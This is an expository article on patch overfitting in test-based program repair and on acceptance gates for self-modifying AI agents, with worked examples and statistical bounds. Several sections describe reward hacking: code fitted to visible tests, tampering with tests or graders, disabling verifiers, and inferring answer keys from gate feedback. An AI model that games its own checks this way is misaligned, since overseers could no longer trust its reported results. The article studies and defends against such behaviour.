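# Passing tests as a specification for self-modifying agents, and the patch overfitting problem

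## Tests, program repair and agents that edit their own code

A self-modifying agent is an AI agent that changes its own code, prompts or tools and then runs with those changes. Most of these agents test each change and keep it if the tests pass or a test score goes up. Software researchers used the same method earlier in automated program repair, where one program searches for a fix to a bug in another and accepts a fix that passes a set of tests. They found that many of these fixes pass every test but are still wrong, a problem they named patch overfitting. The problem matters more when an agent repairs itself, because a wrong fix becomes part of the agent that writes the next one.

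### Tests, oracles and specifications

A specification states what a program must do, such as "given any three numbers, return their median". A test runs the program on one chosen input and checks the result. *Chapter 4* of SWEBOK, a standard guide to software engineering, defines testing as a check of expected behaviour on a finite set of cases, picked from a domain that is usually infinite. Even a finite domain can be too large to test fully. A function of three 32-bit integers has 2^96 possible inputs, about 8 × 10^28, and a careful programmer might test ten of them. A test suite (a collection of tests) is therefore a partial specification given by examples, which fixes the correct answer only for the inputs tested.

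A test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is right. It may be an assertion in the test code, a reference program whose output the new program has to match, a general property, or a person reading the output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, compares real oracles with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if it accepts only behaviour that the ground truth accepts, and complete if it accepts all such behaviour. Real oracles cannot in general be both. A rule for keeping or discarding code will accept some wrong code if it is unsound and reject some correct code if it is incomplete.

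A suite can thus be weak in its oracles or in its inputs, and *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives a wrong patch for each. In the example of weak oracles, a charting library crashed when asked to draw a pie chart with no data. The repair tool jKali inserted a return statement at the top of the drawing method, so the method no longer drew anything. The tests passed because they checked only that no exception occurred, and more inputs of the same kind would not have helped. In the example of weak inputs, a text-replacement function crashed on empty entries in a list. The tool Nopol switched the whole replacement loop on or off according to an unrelated parameter, which happened to be true in every test that had passed before and false in every test that had failed. The oracles were adequate, and a test with a different combination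 of inputs could have exposed the patch.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found even weaker oracles in early repair experiments. Some acceptance tests checked only whether the program ended with exit code 0, the conventional signal of success, and never checked its output.

### The repair loop

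The tools in these examples work by generate-and-validate: they produce many candidate patches and keep those that pass the tests. A run starts from a faulty program and a suite in which at least one test fails. As Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, explain, the failing tests identify the bug, and the passing tests stand for behaviour that the repair must preserve. GenProg, an early and much-studied tool for C programs, goes through the loop like this:

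1. **Locate the fault.** The tool records which statements run during failing tests and which run during passing ones. Statements that the failing tests reach are the candidates for change.
2. **Propose patches.** GenProg deletes code at those places or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program, on the assumption that a correct version of the logic probably exists nearby.
3. **Run the tests.** Each candidate gets a score, a weighted count of the tests it passes. Candidates with better scores are likelier to survive, and GenProg recombines and mutates the survivors to make the next batch.
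4. **Keep what passes.** The search stops when a candidate passes every test, or when time runs out.

The tests are the only requirement this loop uses, whereas a programmer who reads a failing test usually knows what the function is for and treats the test as a hint about it. The score also gives the search little guidance. Qi and colleagues point out that most of the bugs in GenProg's benchmark come with a single failing test, so the broken program already scores one short of the maximum and no partial fix can raise its score. The process can easily degenerate into random search, and it returns the first passing candidate it finds.

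### A worked example

Suppose a function should return the median of three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and its tests are (1,2,3)→2, (2,3,1)→2 and (5,5,5)→5. The faulty version returns *b*, so it fails only on (2,3,1), where it gives 3. The table compares this version with three possible patches on the three tests and two further inputs. The last column counts correct answers over all 729 triples of whole numbers from 1 to 9.

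| Version | (1,2,3) | (2,3,1) | (5,5,5) | (7,8,9) | (2,1,3) | Right, of 729 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty original: return *b* | 2 | 3, wrong | 5 | 8 | 1, wrong | 321 |
| If *a* equals *b* return *a*, otherwise return 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2, wrong | 2 | 139 |
| If *c* < *a* < *b* return *a*, otherwise return *b* | 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 1, wrong | 405 |
| Sort the three and return the middle one | 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 729 |

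All three patches pass all three tests, so each is a plausible patch, meaning a code change that passes every test used to judge it. Only the sorting version is a correct patch, one that meets the intended requirement even in cases the tests don't cover. The other two are overfitting patches, which are plausible but not correct.

The patch with the constant 2 is worse than the original buggy code, giving fewer than half as many right answers, while the patch with the extra comparison is an improvement. Yet both get the same result from the test suite as the correct version. Adding one more test does not rule out both faulty patches, because the input (7,8,9) catches only the patch with the constant and (2,1,3) catches only the other.

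Something very close to this happened when Smith and colleagues ran GenProg on a student's median function that failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. One resulting patch passed all six tests used to build it but failed two of the seven in a separate suite, which the instructor had written from the assignment. The student's faulty version had passed both of those tests, (6,2,8) and (8,6,2). With the same program and the same six tests but a different random seed, GenProg produced another patch that returns the third number in all remaining cases. This patch is right on every input. Smith and colleagues object to the equality checks it kept from the student's code, but if two of three numbers are equal, that number is the median. So chance in the search decided between a correct patch and a harmful one, and a user could not have told from the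 six passing tests which one GenProg had produced.

Correctness in this sense depends on what the developer intended. An intention can't be executed, so researchers usually use the developer's own fix as a reference. *ComPass* (2026), a paper on the automatic detection of wrong patches, counts a plausible patch as correct if it is semantically equivalent to what the developer intended, and as overfitting otherwise. The developer's fix is an imperfect reference because developers make mistakes too, and because two patches can differ in a case where the requirement allows either behaviour.

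### When the program under repair is the agent

The AI agents discussed here consist of a language model and a harness, which is the code, prompts and tools around the model. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, call the harness a scaffold and trace the idea of self-rewriting programs back several decades. The best-known theoretical design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite increases expected utility. Nobody knows how to supply such proofs for a harness built around a language model, so current systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine use test results instead.

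Self-modifying agents use almost the same loop. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describe four stages: diagnose failures from records of past runs, propose edits to the harness, validate the edited version, and deploy it. The model's weights stay fixed. In *Self-Harness* (2026), for example, an agent built on the model GLM-5 edited its harness so that changes to its working environment persisted between shell commands and it moved sooner from exploring to writing and testing. Its pass rate rose from 46.1% to 57.0%.

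The acceptance gate is the rule for deciding, from test results, whether to keep a proposed self-modification. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) define the next agent, A(t+1), as the edited candidate if the candidate passes, and otherwise as the old agent, A(t). They also distinguish self-modification from fixing a bug in someone's repository, which changes the code the agent was working on. Self-modification is a lasting change to the agent's own parts that affects how it does later tasks, and a good result on the current task does not establish that such a change was an improvement.

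Gates vary a good deal in strictness. *Veritas* (2026), on a system that generates verifiers for agent tasks, describes how the developers changed their gate during the project. In early rounds, an edit passed if the average change over several benchmarks was positive, no benchmark got worse and the regression checks passed. By the last rounds, an edit needed a p-value below 0.05 in a paired permutation test pooled over two runs, and it also had to improve results in the confirmation run.

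A gate can keep a change that is wrong or no improvement (false acceptance) or refuse a good one (false rejection). In an experiment by Shah and Kathrotia, one proposed edit raised the number of turns an agent could take on a task from 12 to 18. The agent then solved more development tasks but fewer validation tasks, and it exceeded a cap on computing cost, so the edit failed the gate. The validation set held only eight tasks, so a single task changes the score by 12.5 percentage points, and the drop in accuracy is weak evidence against the edit. Exceeding the cost cap was still enough to reject it under the rule they had set.

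Accepting a bad patch also does more harm in self-modification than in ordinary repair, most obviously because the fault can affect later changes. Unlike a bad patch to a sorting function, a bad patch to an agent's file-search tool affects how the agent looks for its next fault, and so which patches it proposes from then on. Zhou and colleagues describe the same effect in agents that store reusable procedures, or "skills". A defective skill can shape the skills the agent writes later, and deleting the original does not remove the defects from those later skills.

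The code an agent can edit may also include the tests or the program that runs them. A typical harness has a verification component that runs tests before the agent declares a task finished, and improving that component is a legitimate aim of self-modification. The grader whose score is used to accept or reject edits must be separate, and the agent must not be able to change it. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), the editing agent can write only to the harness's workspace, while the verifier and the model's configuration are read-only. The paper's stated reason is that an unconstrained agent could raise its score without improving the harness, by disabling the verifier, switching to a different model or increasing its reasoning budget.

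A repair tool tries many candidates against the same tests but stops at the first success. A self-modifying agent continues, and each accepted change becomes the baseline for the next. The usual rule is to keep a candidate if its score on a small, reused set of tasks went up. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a statistical acceptance gate, compares this rule to a researcher testing many hypotheses on one dataset and reporting whatever reaches significance. If a useless edit has a 5% chance of passing by luck, sixty useless edits will produce three false acceptances on average. Under the usual rule, the chance for each edit can be far higher than 5%, because random variation raises a score about as often as it lowers it.

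### Three ways to pass without being right

An overfitting patch can come about innocently or otherwise, but what the code does is enough to sort the cases.

An honest but incomplete fix applies a rule that would make sense even if the tests did not exist, but covers only some inputs. For example, the median patch with the extra comparison repairs one ordering of the three numbers and leaves others broken. "Honest" here describes the code, which does not refer to any particular test.

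Code fitted to the known tests does depend on them. The constant 2 in the other median patch comes only from the expected outputs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), on rewards for coding agents, lists the usual signs of fitted code, such as branches on sample inputs, expected strings, local file paths or the names of test fixtures. Fitted code is sometimes hard to tell from an incomplete fix. In one of the paper's cases, an agent patching a PHP date library added a branch to match the configuration in a visible test. The branch might also serve other users, and the only way to find out is to try the code on other configurations.

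Tampering is changing what runs, judges or records the tests, rather than the code under test. In the median example, editing the second test to expect 3 would let the original buggy code pass. *The Verification Horizon* counts weakened assertions, altered reference outputs and newly skipped tests as tampering. Fitted code and tampering are both forms of reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

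These cases call for different checks, and the setup of *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, shows why. The agent works in a folder that holds a programming problem, its solution file, a file of test cases and the script that runs them, and it can edit all four. *EvilGenie* first removes a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. The tests left in the folder are visible tests, whose content or results the agent sees while working, and the removed ones are held-out tests, which are kept from it until the end. A solution that looks up its answers in the test file will usually fail the held-out tests, and an incomplete fix may fail them too. Held-out tests help against tampering only if they run somewhere the agent cannot write. They also stay held out only while their results do not influence the search. A validation set that is used repeatedly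 to decide which changes to accept therefore counts as visible, even if the agent never reads its tests.

An agent that tampers with its tests may still have written correct code. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to the test files as reward hacking, but not reading them, so some of the episodes it counts contain a correct solution. This is reasonable because once an agent has altered the tests, a pass is no longer evidence about the code, and someone has to check the code another way.

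A system can exploit weak tests without wanting to. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about evolutionary search, has examples from systems with nothing resembling intent. When GenProg was used to repair a sorting program whose tests checked only that the output was in order, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched target files on disk. One randomly generated program deleted the target files, and because of how the scoring code handled missing files, it and all its competitors received perfect scores.

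## What theory says about a program selected by tests

### One program, then ten thousand

Suppose a single program, finished before the tests were chosen, gives wrong output on a share ε of the inputs it receives in use. One test drawn at random from those inputs misses the fault with probability 1 − ε, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^n. At ε = 0.05, a hundred tests all miss it only 0.6% of the time. Even sixty passed tests are fair evidence that a program fails on fewer than 5% of inputs, because a worse program would pass them all less than 5% of the time. They are weak evidence against rare faults, because a program that fails on one input in a thousand passes all sixty 94% of the time.

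By this formula, the two overfitting median patches from the worked example were unlikely to pass three tests on random triples of whole numbers from 1 to 9. The patch with the extra comparison would pass all three about 17% of the time, and the patch with the constant 2 would do so less than 1% of the time. Both passed their three tests because the search that produced them discards any patch that fails.

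Suppose a search tries 10,000 wrong candidates, each of which fails on 5% of inputs, and runs each on the same 100 random tests. The tests reject more than 99% of them, but on average about 59 pass. If the search also finds 5 correct candidates, which always pass, then about 64 candidates pass in total, and one chosen at random has about an 8% chance of being correct. With 50 correct candidates, the chance would be about 46%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how rare correct candidates are in the search space, which researchers have since measured for real repair tools.

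Selection also changes which faults remain. A candidate that fails on 1% of inputs passes 100 tests 37% of the time, about sixty times as often as one that fails on 5%. If a search produces both kinds in equal numbers, nearly all the wrong candidates that survive have the rarer fault, which is harder to find later.

A guarantee for the whole search has to cover every candidate. If N candidates each fail on at least a share ε of inputs, the probability that any of them passes is at most N(1 − ε)^n. This is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their chances. It holds even if the candidates share the same bugs. Since (1 − ε)^n is at most e^(−εn), the probability stays below a chosen level δ when

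n ≥ ln(N/δ)/ε.

For 10,000 candidates, with ε and δ both 0.05, about 244 tests are enough. Ten times as many candidates would need only 46 more, so a much larger search needs few extra tests if the list of candidates does not depend on the tests. But the guarantee covers only candidates that fail on at least 5% of inputs. A candidate that fails on 1% of inputs has an almost 9% chance of passing all 244 tests.

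### What feedback costs

A self-modifying agent chooses each proposal based on whether the gate accepted or rejected its earlier ones, so its proposals do not come from a fixed list. If the agent's random choices are fixed, its behaviour depends only on the gate's results. Its first proposal is then a single program, its second is one of two, and its third is one of four. Over T accept-or-reject results, the possible proposals form a tree of about 2^T programs.

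The agent follows only one path through this tree, but the tests determine which path, so the guarantee must cover the whole tree. The tree itself does not depend on the tests, which means the union bound applies with N = 2^T:

n ≥ (T ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The number of tests now grows linearly with the number of answers, at about 14 tests per answer when ε = 0.05. For T = 200 answers, that is about 2,800 tests, compared with 166 for a list of 200 programs fixed in advance.

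How much the tree branches depends on the gate. A repair tool that receives only pass or fail and stops at its first success gets only rejections until then, so its tree is a single path and the feedback doesn't increase the number of tests needed. The tree starts to branch when the search continues after an acceptance, as it does in self-modification, and it branches much more if the gate returns a score. The table gives the number of tests that suffice in several cases, all with ε = δ = 0.05.

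| What the agent learns while searching | Programs to cover | Tests that suffice, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; one program | 1 | 60 |
| Nothing; a list of 200 | 200 | 166 |
| Nothing; a list of 10,000 | 10,000 | 244 |
| Accept or reject, for up to 200 proposals, stopping at the tenth acceptance | 2.4 × 10^16 | 814 |
| Accept or reject, for 200 proposals | 1.6 × 10^60 | 2,800 |
| How many tests passed, for 200 proposals | more than 10^900 | 43,000 |

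These are worst-case figures, and an agent that ignores most of the feedback would need fewer tests.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves the general form of this argument. It concerns holdout sets, which are data that researchers keep back to check a model but in practice consult many times. If earlier analyses of a dataset return k bits in total, at most 2^k different analyses can come next. If each would mislead with probability at most β on fresh data, the one chosen misleads with probability at most 2^k × β.

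A competitor can easily overfit a holdout set this way on purpose. Suppose the test set has 1,000 yes-or-no items, and a competitor who knows nothing about the task submits 200 sets of random guesses, learning only whether each set scored above one half. The competitor flips every answer in the sets that scored below half, then takes a majority vote over all 200. The combined answers match about 64% of the test labels, but the same procedure is right only half the time on new items, so the 14 extra points come entirely from the 200 bits of feedback.

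One defence is to reveal less about the holdout set. Thresholdout, an algorithm from Dwork and colleagues, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. It can answer a number of questions exponential in the size of the holdout set, provided that the analyst overfits only a limited number of times.

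*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives a simpler rule for the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, which is to show a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise to show the old one again. With a margin of one percentage point, the leaderboard can show at most about a hundred improvements, however many submissions arrive, so the tree of possible submissions stays small. For k submissions and n test items, the worst-case error is of order (log k / n)^(1/3), whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it grows with the square root of k. An acceptance gate with a margin limits leakage in a similar way, but a gate that accepts any increase and reports the score reveals information about the tests with every submission.

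This protection weakens when one competitor has many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A self-modifying agent that keeps an archive of versions, each with its own best score, is much like a competitor with many accounts.

Overfitting in practice can be far milder than the worst case. Blum and Hardt replayed the submissions from a real competition on Kaggle, a company that hosts such contests. They found little overfitting on the ordinary leaderboard, and their own ranking did not differ significantly from it. Those competitors were mostly trying to solve the task. An automated search does not favour real solutions over overfitted ones unless someone designs it to, so it is risky to assume that it will overfit as little.

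### Readable tests and unfamiliar inputs

These calculations all assume that the agent learns about the tests only through the gate's answers. If it can open the test file, it can write a lookup table with one entry per test, which is certain to pass a suite of any size. For the median of three 32-bit integers, a table built from ten tests is sure to be right on only ten of the 2^96 inputs. The union bound is no longer useful either, because each test with a yes-or-no answer doubles the number of programs the agent might write after reading the file, but multiplies a wrong program's chance of passing by only 0.95. For n tests the bound is therefore 1.9^n, which grows with every added test.

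If the tests have yes-or-no answers and the gate reports which ones failed, an agent can work out the whole answer key from a single submission, without access to the file that contains it.

A guarantee can hold even if the agent has read the tests, provided it covers every program the agent can submit. Suppose the agent may submit only patches of 100 characters from an alphabet of 64, which allows 64^100 patches. About 8,400 tests are enough to rule out all those that fail on 5% or more of inputs, including any the agent would write after seeing the answers. A patch that short cannot store 8,400 unrelated answers, so to pass it must capture some pattern in them.

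A finite test suite can prove a program correct if the set of possible programs is narrow enough. For a median function that only compares its three inputs and returns one of them, thirteen tests are enough, one for each way to order three numbers when ties are allowed. Such a function behaves the same way on all inputs with the same ordering. The patch with the constant 2 falls outside this set because it can return a number that is not among its inputs. It would pass tests made from all six orderings of 1, 2 and 3, since the median is 2 each time.

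The classical theory of test adequacy describes when passing a test suite can prove a program correct. In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart called a criterion for choosing tests reliable if all suites that satisfy it give the same verdict on a program, and valid if, whenever the program is wrong, at least one of those suites exposes it. Passing one suite chosen by a reliable and valid criterion therefore proves the program correct. But both properties depend on which faults the program has, which the tester does not know. In 1982 Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin studied correctness relative to a "neighbourhood" of similar programs, where the tests need only expose the wrong programs in that set. They connected generating such tests automatically to deciding whether two programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can do in general. In practice someone has to assume which kinds of mistake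 are possible, and an agent that can write arbitrary code may make other kinds.

The probability calculations also assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Suppose one kind of input makes up one case in 10,000 among the tests but one in ten after deployment. A program that gets every such case wrong passes 244 random tests almost 98% of the time but fails on a tenth of its inputs after deployment. If that kind of input never appears among the tests, running more of them won't detect the fault. More generally, the failure rate in use can exceed the rate under test by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs.

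Developers rarely draw tests at random. They pick cases they think matter, which can expose a suspected fault much faster than random sampling. But kinds of input that nobody thought of go untested, and the formulas then provide little information about the failure rate in use.

### A cap on what the agent can become

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) applies the idea of a limited set of possible programs to self-modification. It measures the size of a set of predictors by its capacity, usually its VC dimension. For yes-or-no predictors, the VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the set contains a predictor for every possible pattern of answers. Some predictor in the set will get a perfect score on those inputs whatever the correct answers are, so a perfect score there is no evidence that the predictor has learned anything.

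Wang and colleagues' theorem concerns distribution-free learning. A set of predictors is learnable in this sense if some finite sample size is enough, whatever distribution the data come from, to find with high probability a predictor nearly as good as the best in the set. They prove that the predictors an agent can reach through self-modification are learnable if and only if the whole reachable set has finite VC dimension. The agent runs only one program at a time, and a set containing one program has VC dimension zero, but the programs it could have moved to may include a match for every possible answer key.

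Their example is a classifier that uses the sign of a polynomial. The agent may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever doing so increases its own measure of utility on the data it has. A ceiling on the degree keeps capacity bounded. Without one, each step can look like an improvement while the set of reachable classifiers grows past what any fixed amount of data can support. They compare this to a coding agent that adds templates, memories and planning steps because each one improves results on a visible test suite.

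Wang and colleagues also propose an acceptance rule with two conditions. The new version must belong to a set of predictors that has bounded capacity and was fixed before anyone looked at the validation data. It must also reduce validation error by more than 2ε_V + τ, where ε_V bounds the gap between validation error and true error for every predictor in the set, and τ is the improvement required. With high probability, each accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least τ. The agent can reuse the same validation data any number of times, because the bound covers every predictor in the set. The required improvement also limits how many edits the agent can accept. If the true error starts at 40%, the best predictor in the set has a true error of 10%, and τ is 2 points, the agent can accept at most 15 edits.

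Capping a coding agent's capacity is easy, but making the cap tight enough to be useful is hard. Limiting the harness to 100 kilobytes bounds its capacity, because only a finite number of files are that small. But by the earlier formula, ruling out every such harness that fails on 5% of inputs would take about 11 million tests. That figure allows for arbitrary code. A tighter cap would require restricting the agent to a language of edits whose capacity can be calculated. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that computable capacity limits may be loose, and that keeping them valid when an agent changes several parts at once is an open problem.

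The theorem is also about the worst case over all distributions. Large neural networks often generalise well even when capacity bounds would predict poor results, so an agent with unbounded capacity may keep improving in practice, but without the guarantee. For the evaluation objective, the theorem assumes a fixed measure of error, and validation data drawn independently from the same fixed distribution as the training data and the later cases. The agent must also be unable to weaken the acceptance rule.

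In the later position paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a finite set of behavioural tests certifies only the current version of an agent. They want evaluators also to check whether the agent can still learn from correction after it has changed itself. An agent could lose this ability through edits that leave its test results nearly unchanged.

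### An error budget for a series of changes

Another approach is to collect fresh evidence for each change. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proofs that the original Gödel machine requires with statistical tests. The system can generate candidates by any method. Once it has picked one, it freezes that candidate and scores both it and the current version on the same newly sampled cases. It adopts the candidate only if the test shows an improvement at a significance level set in advance.

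The significance levels get smaller over time. For the k-th test, one valid choice is

α_k = δ/(k(k + 1)).

These levels add up to δ over an unlimited number of tests. With δ = 0.05, the first test has a level of 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. By the union bound, the probability of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%, even though each candidate depends on everything that happened before. The calculation doesn't have to cover a tree of 2^T programs, because the system fixes each candidate before it samples the cases used to test it.

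However, testing each change on fresh cases takes many cases. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a sample size that is sufficient for a simple version of the test. By that formula, about 51,000 paired cases at the first test and about 113,000 at the hundredth are enough for an 80% chance of accepting a true improvement of 2 percentage points. More efficient tests can need fewer, but agent benchmarks often have only a few hundred tasks. A reused test set must grow with the number of answers taken from it, while this method uses up a new set each time. Either way, the total evidence needed grows at least in proportion to the number of changes tested.

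In one of their experiments, the system adjusted the settings of a numerical integration routine over 40 rounds, and the researchers could calculate the true value of every setting. A rule that adopted any change that looked better on eight cases made at least one bad change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The full method made no bad changes, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, with about nine times as many evaluations. But an ordinary test at the 5% level, without any shared budget, also made no bad changes and used fewer evaluations than the full method.

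In simulations with random candidates, between 0.15% and 0.20% of runs under the shared budget had at least one false acceptance, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% under ordinary tests. Almost all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, and agents using it ended up worse because they rejected more good changes. For a small true improvement, the chance of acceptance was 29% at the ordinary 5% level and under 5% at the level for the tenth test. The shared budget seems like a poor trade when a useless change is harmless and easy to undo, but it makes more sense when the change adds code that later versions have to carry.

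The guarantee applies to a stated objective, the average score under a fixed scoring rule and a fixed distribution of cases. Wu and colleagues say that a careful error budget cannot repair a misspecified objective. If the score ignores some behaviour, the system can adopt a long series of certified improvements while that behaviour gets worse. Their method also requires that the agent cannot alter the evaluator, the confirmation data or the record of how much of the error budget it has used.

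Even an average over the right tasks can hide losses on individual ones. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, separate the gain on tasks the agent used to fail from the change on tasks it used to solve. If Z is the current failure rate, L is the contribution of the formerly failed tasks to the overall score, and d is the largest average change allowed on the others, the overall gain is at least

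L − (1 − Z)d.

If an agent fails on 40% of tasks and d = 0.05, the formula guarantees an improvement only when an edit contributes more than 0.03 on the failures.

This rule eventually stops approving changes, because an agent that already does well has few failures left to fix. If every task scores 0 or 1, d is 0.05 and measurement error adds another 0.05, no change can pass once the agent solves about 90% of tasks. Better changes may still exist, but the rule counts the largest permitted loss against every candidate. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's actual losses can allow the agent to improve past that point. Their main guarantee assumes a fixed distribution of user tasks, and they subtract the accumulated drift if that distribution changes.

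In some systems, the agent itself causes the drift, for example by choosing its training cases, writing its own tests or changing which tasks users bring to it. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on the method of Wu and colleagues and points out that the standard theorems do not cover this kind of feedback loop. The agent will not necessarily get worse, and the guarantee may still hold, at least approximately, but nobody has proved it.

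### When the score is only a proxy

Sampling error disappears if an evaluator can run unlimited tests, but the score may still measure the wrong thing. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in reinforcement learning, where a policy decides which action an agent takes in each situation and a reward function scores the results. The paper calls a true reward and the proxy that stands in for it hackable if switching from one policy to another can increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward.

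The median example fits this definition, with programs in place of policies. A search that moved from the original buggy function to the patch with the constant 2 would increase the number of tests passed, which is the proxy, but reduce the share of all inputs answered correctly, which is the true value.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. Suppose a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen each have a true value of 1, and the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms has a higher proxy score but a lower true value than another. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but has a lower true value.

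The proxy that counts two rooms is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else scores 0.6 on the proxy, and its true value is also 0.6. A robot that cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen scores only 0.5 on the proxy, but its true value is 1.5.

Their main theorem shows that this happens in general. If the set of policies includes all small adjustments to the action probabilities around some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because each expected reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Unless the two functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small adjustment to the policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering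 only policies that already score close to the maximum does not help, because that set also contains such adjustments.

For a finite set of policies, by contrast, there is almost always a proxy that cannot be hacked and is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This case is closer to that of an agent choosing among programs of limited length. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem's conditions by requiring that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on a single line. The theorem is little help to someone designing a test suite, because its proof starts from the true reward and changes it gradually until a strict preference becomes a tie. The designer would therefore need to know the true reward already.

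*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that, even with the correct reward, a simulator that responds differently from the real environment can reverse the ranking of two policies, and that this is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies. The result is relevant to agents whose tests run against simulated services or mock databases. Unlike with rewards, limiting the agent to a finite set of policies does not guarantee that a safe but imperfect simulator exists.

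These theorems assume a fixed true reward and exact knowledge of every policy's average score. They show that the set contains a bad exchange of one policy for another, but not that a search will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, since it counts tiny reversals and reversals between policies that no realistic search would visit. They recommend limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating the result before deployment.

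Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward for some reference policy is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference. For a self-modifying agent, the natural reference is the version before any self-modification. Checking whether the final agent is worse than that version requires a measure of performance other than the score used to select it.

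## Held-out test experiments on early program repair tools

### Reported, plausible and correct repairs

In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source C programs, at about $8 per bug. Developers of two related tools later reported results on bugs from the same collection, with RSRepair fixing 24 of 24 and AE fixing 54 of 105. In all three cases, a bug counted as fixed once a patch passed the tests that had guided the search.

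Qi and colleagues re-examined these patches in 2015. To check whether each patch was plausible, they applied it, rebuilt the program, ran it on the inputs from the original tests and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Then they read each plausible patch in context to decide whether it was correct. For every patch they judged wrong, they wrote a new test that it failed. For RSRepair, they examined only the first five patches for each bug.

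| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Most of the reported patches failed tests they had supposedly passed. All 304 of GenProg's implausible patches were for two programs, the image library libtiff and the PHP interpreter. In libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, and 137 of the 155 patches GenProg accepted gave wrong output on the test inputs.

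The PHP tests had a more unusual fault. The script that runs them is itself written in PHP, and GenProg's test harness ran it on the newly patched interpreter. A patch could therefore pass by making the script exit with code 0 even though a test had failed, or by crashing the script, because the harness ignored the part of the exit status that records a crash. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches were plausible. Passing in either way counts as tampering, although GenProg was not designed to do this. A self-modifying agent has the same problem if its acceptance gate runs on the code the agent has just edited.

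### A tool that only deletes

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 only removed functionality. They were equivalent to deleting one statement or block, or to inserting a single return or exit. Typically, the failing test was the only one that used a feature, so removing the feature stopped the failure without affecting any other test. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for integer overflow, and the patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. A patch to the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

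Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It can force an if condition to be always true or always false, insert a return statement, or delete a statement. Kali's search space held fewer than 1,700 candidate patches for any bug, while those of the earlier tools seem to have held tens of thousands. It still found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, at least as many of each as any of the earlier tools. For two of those three bugs, the developers' own fix was also to delete an if statement.

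Kali is useful as a control. If a repair tool finds plausible patches for no more bugs than Kali does, passing tests is no evidence that the tool can write a repair. Kali's wrong patches also helped to locate faults, because they often changed the same line or function as the developer's fix.

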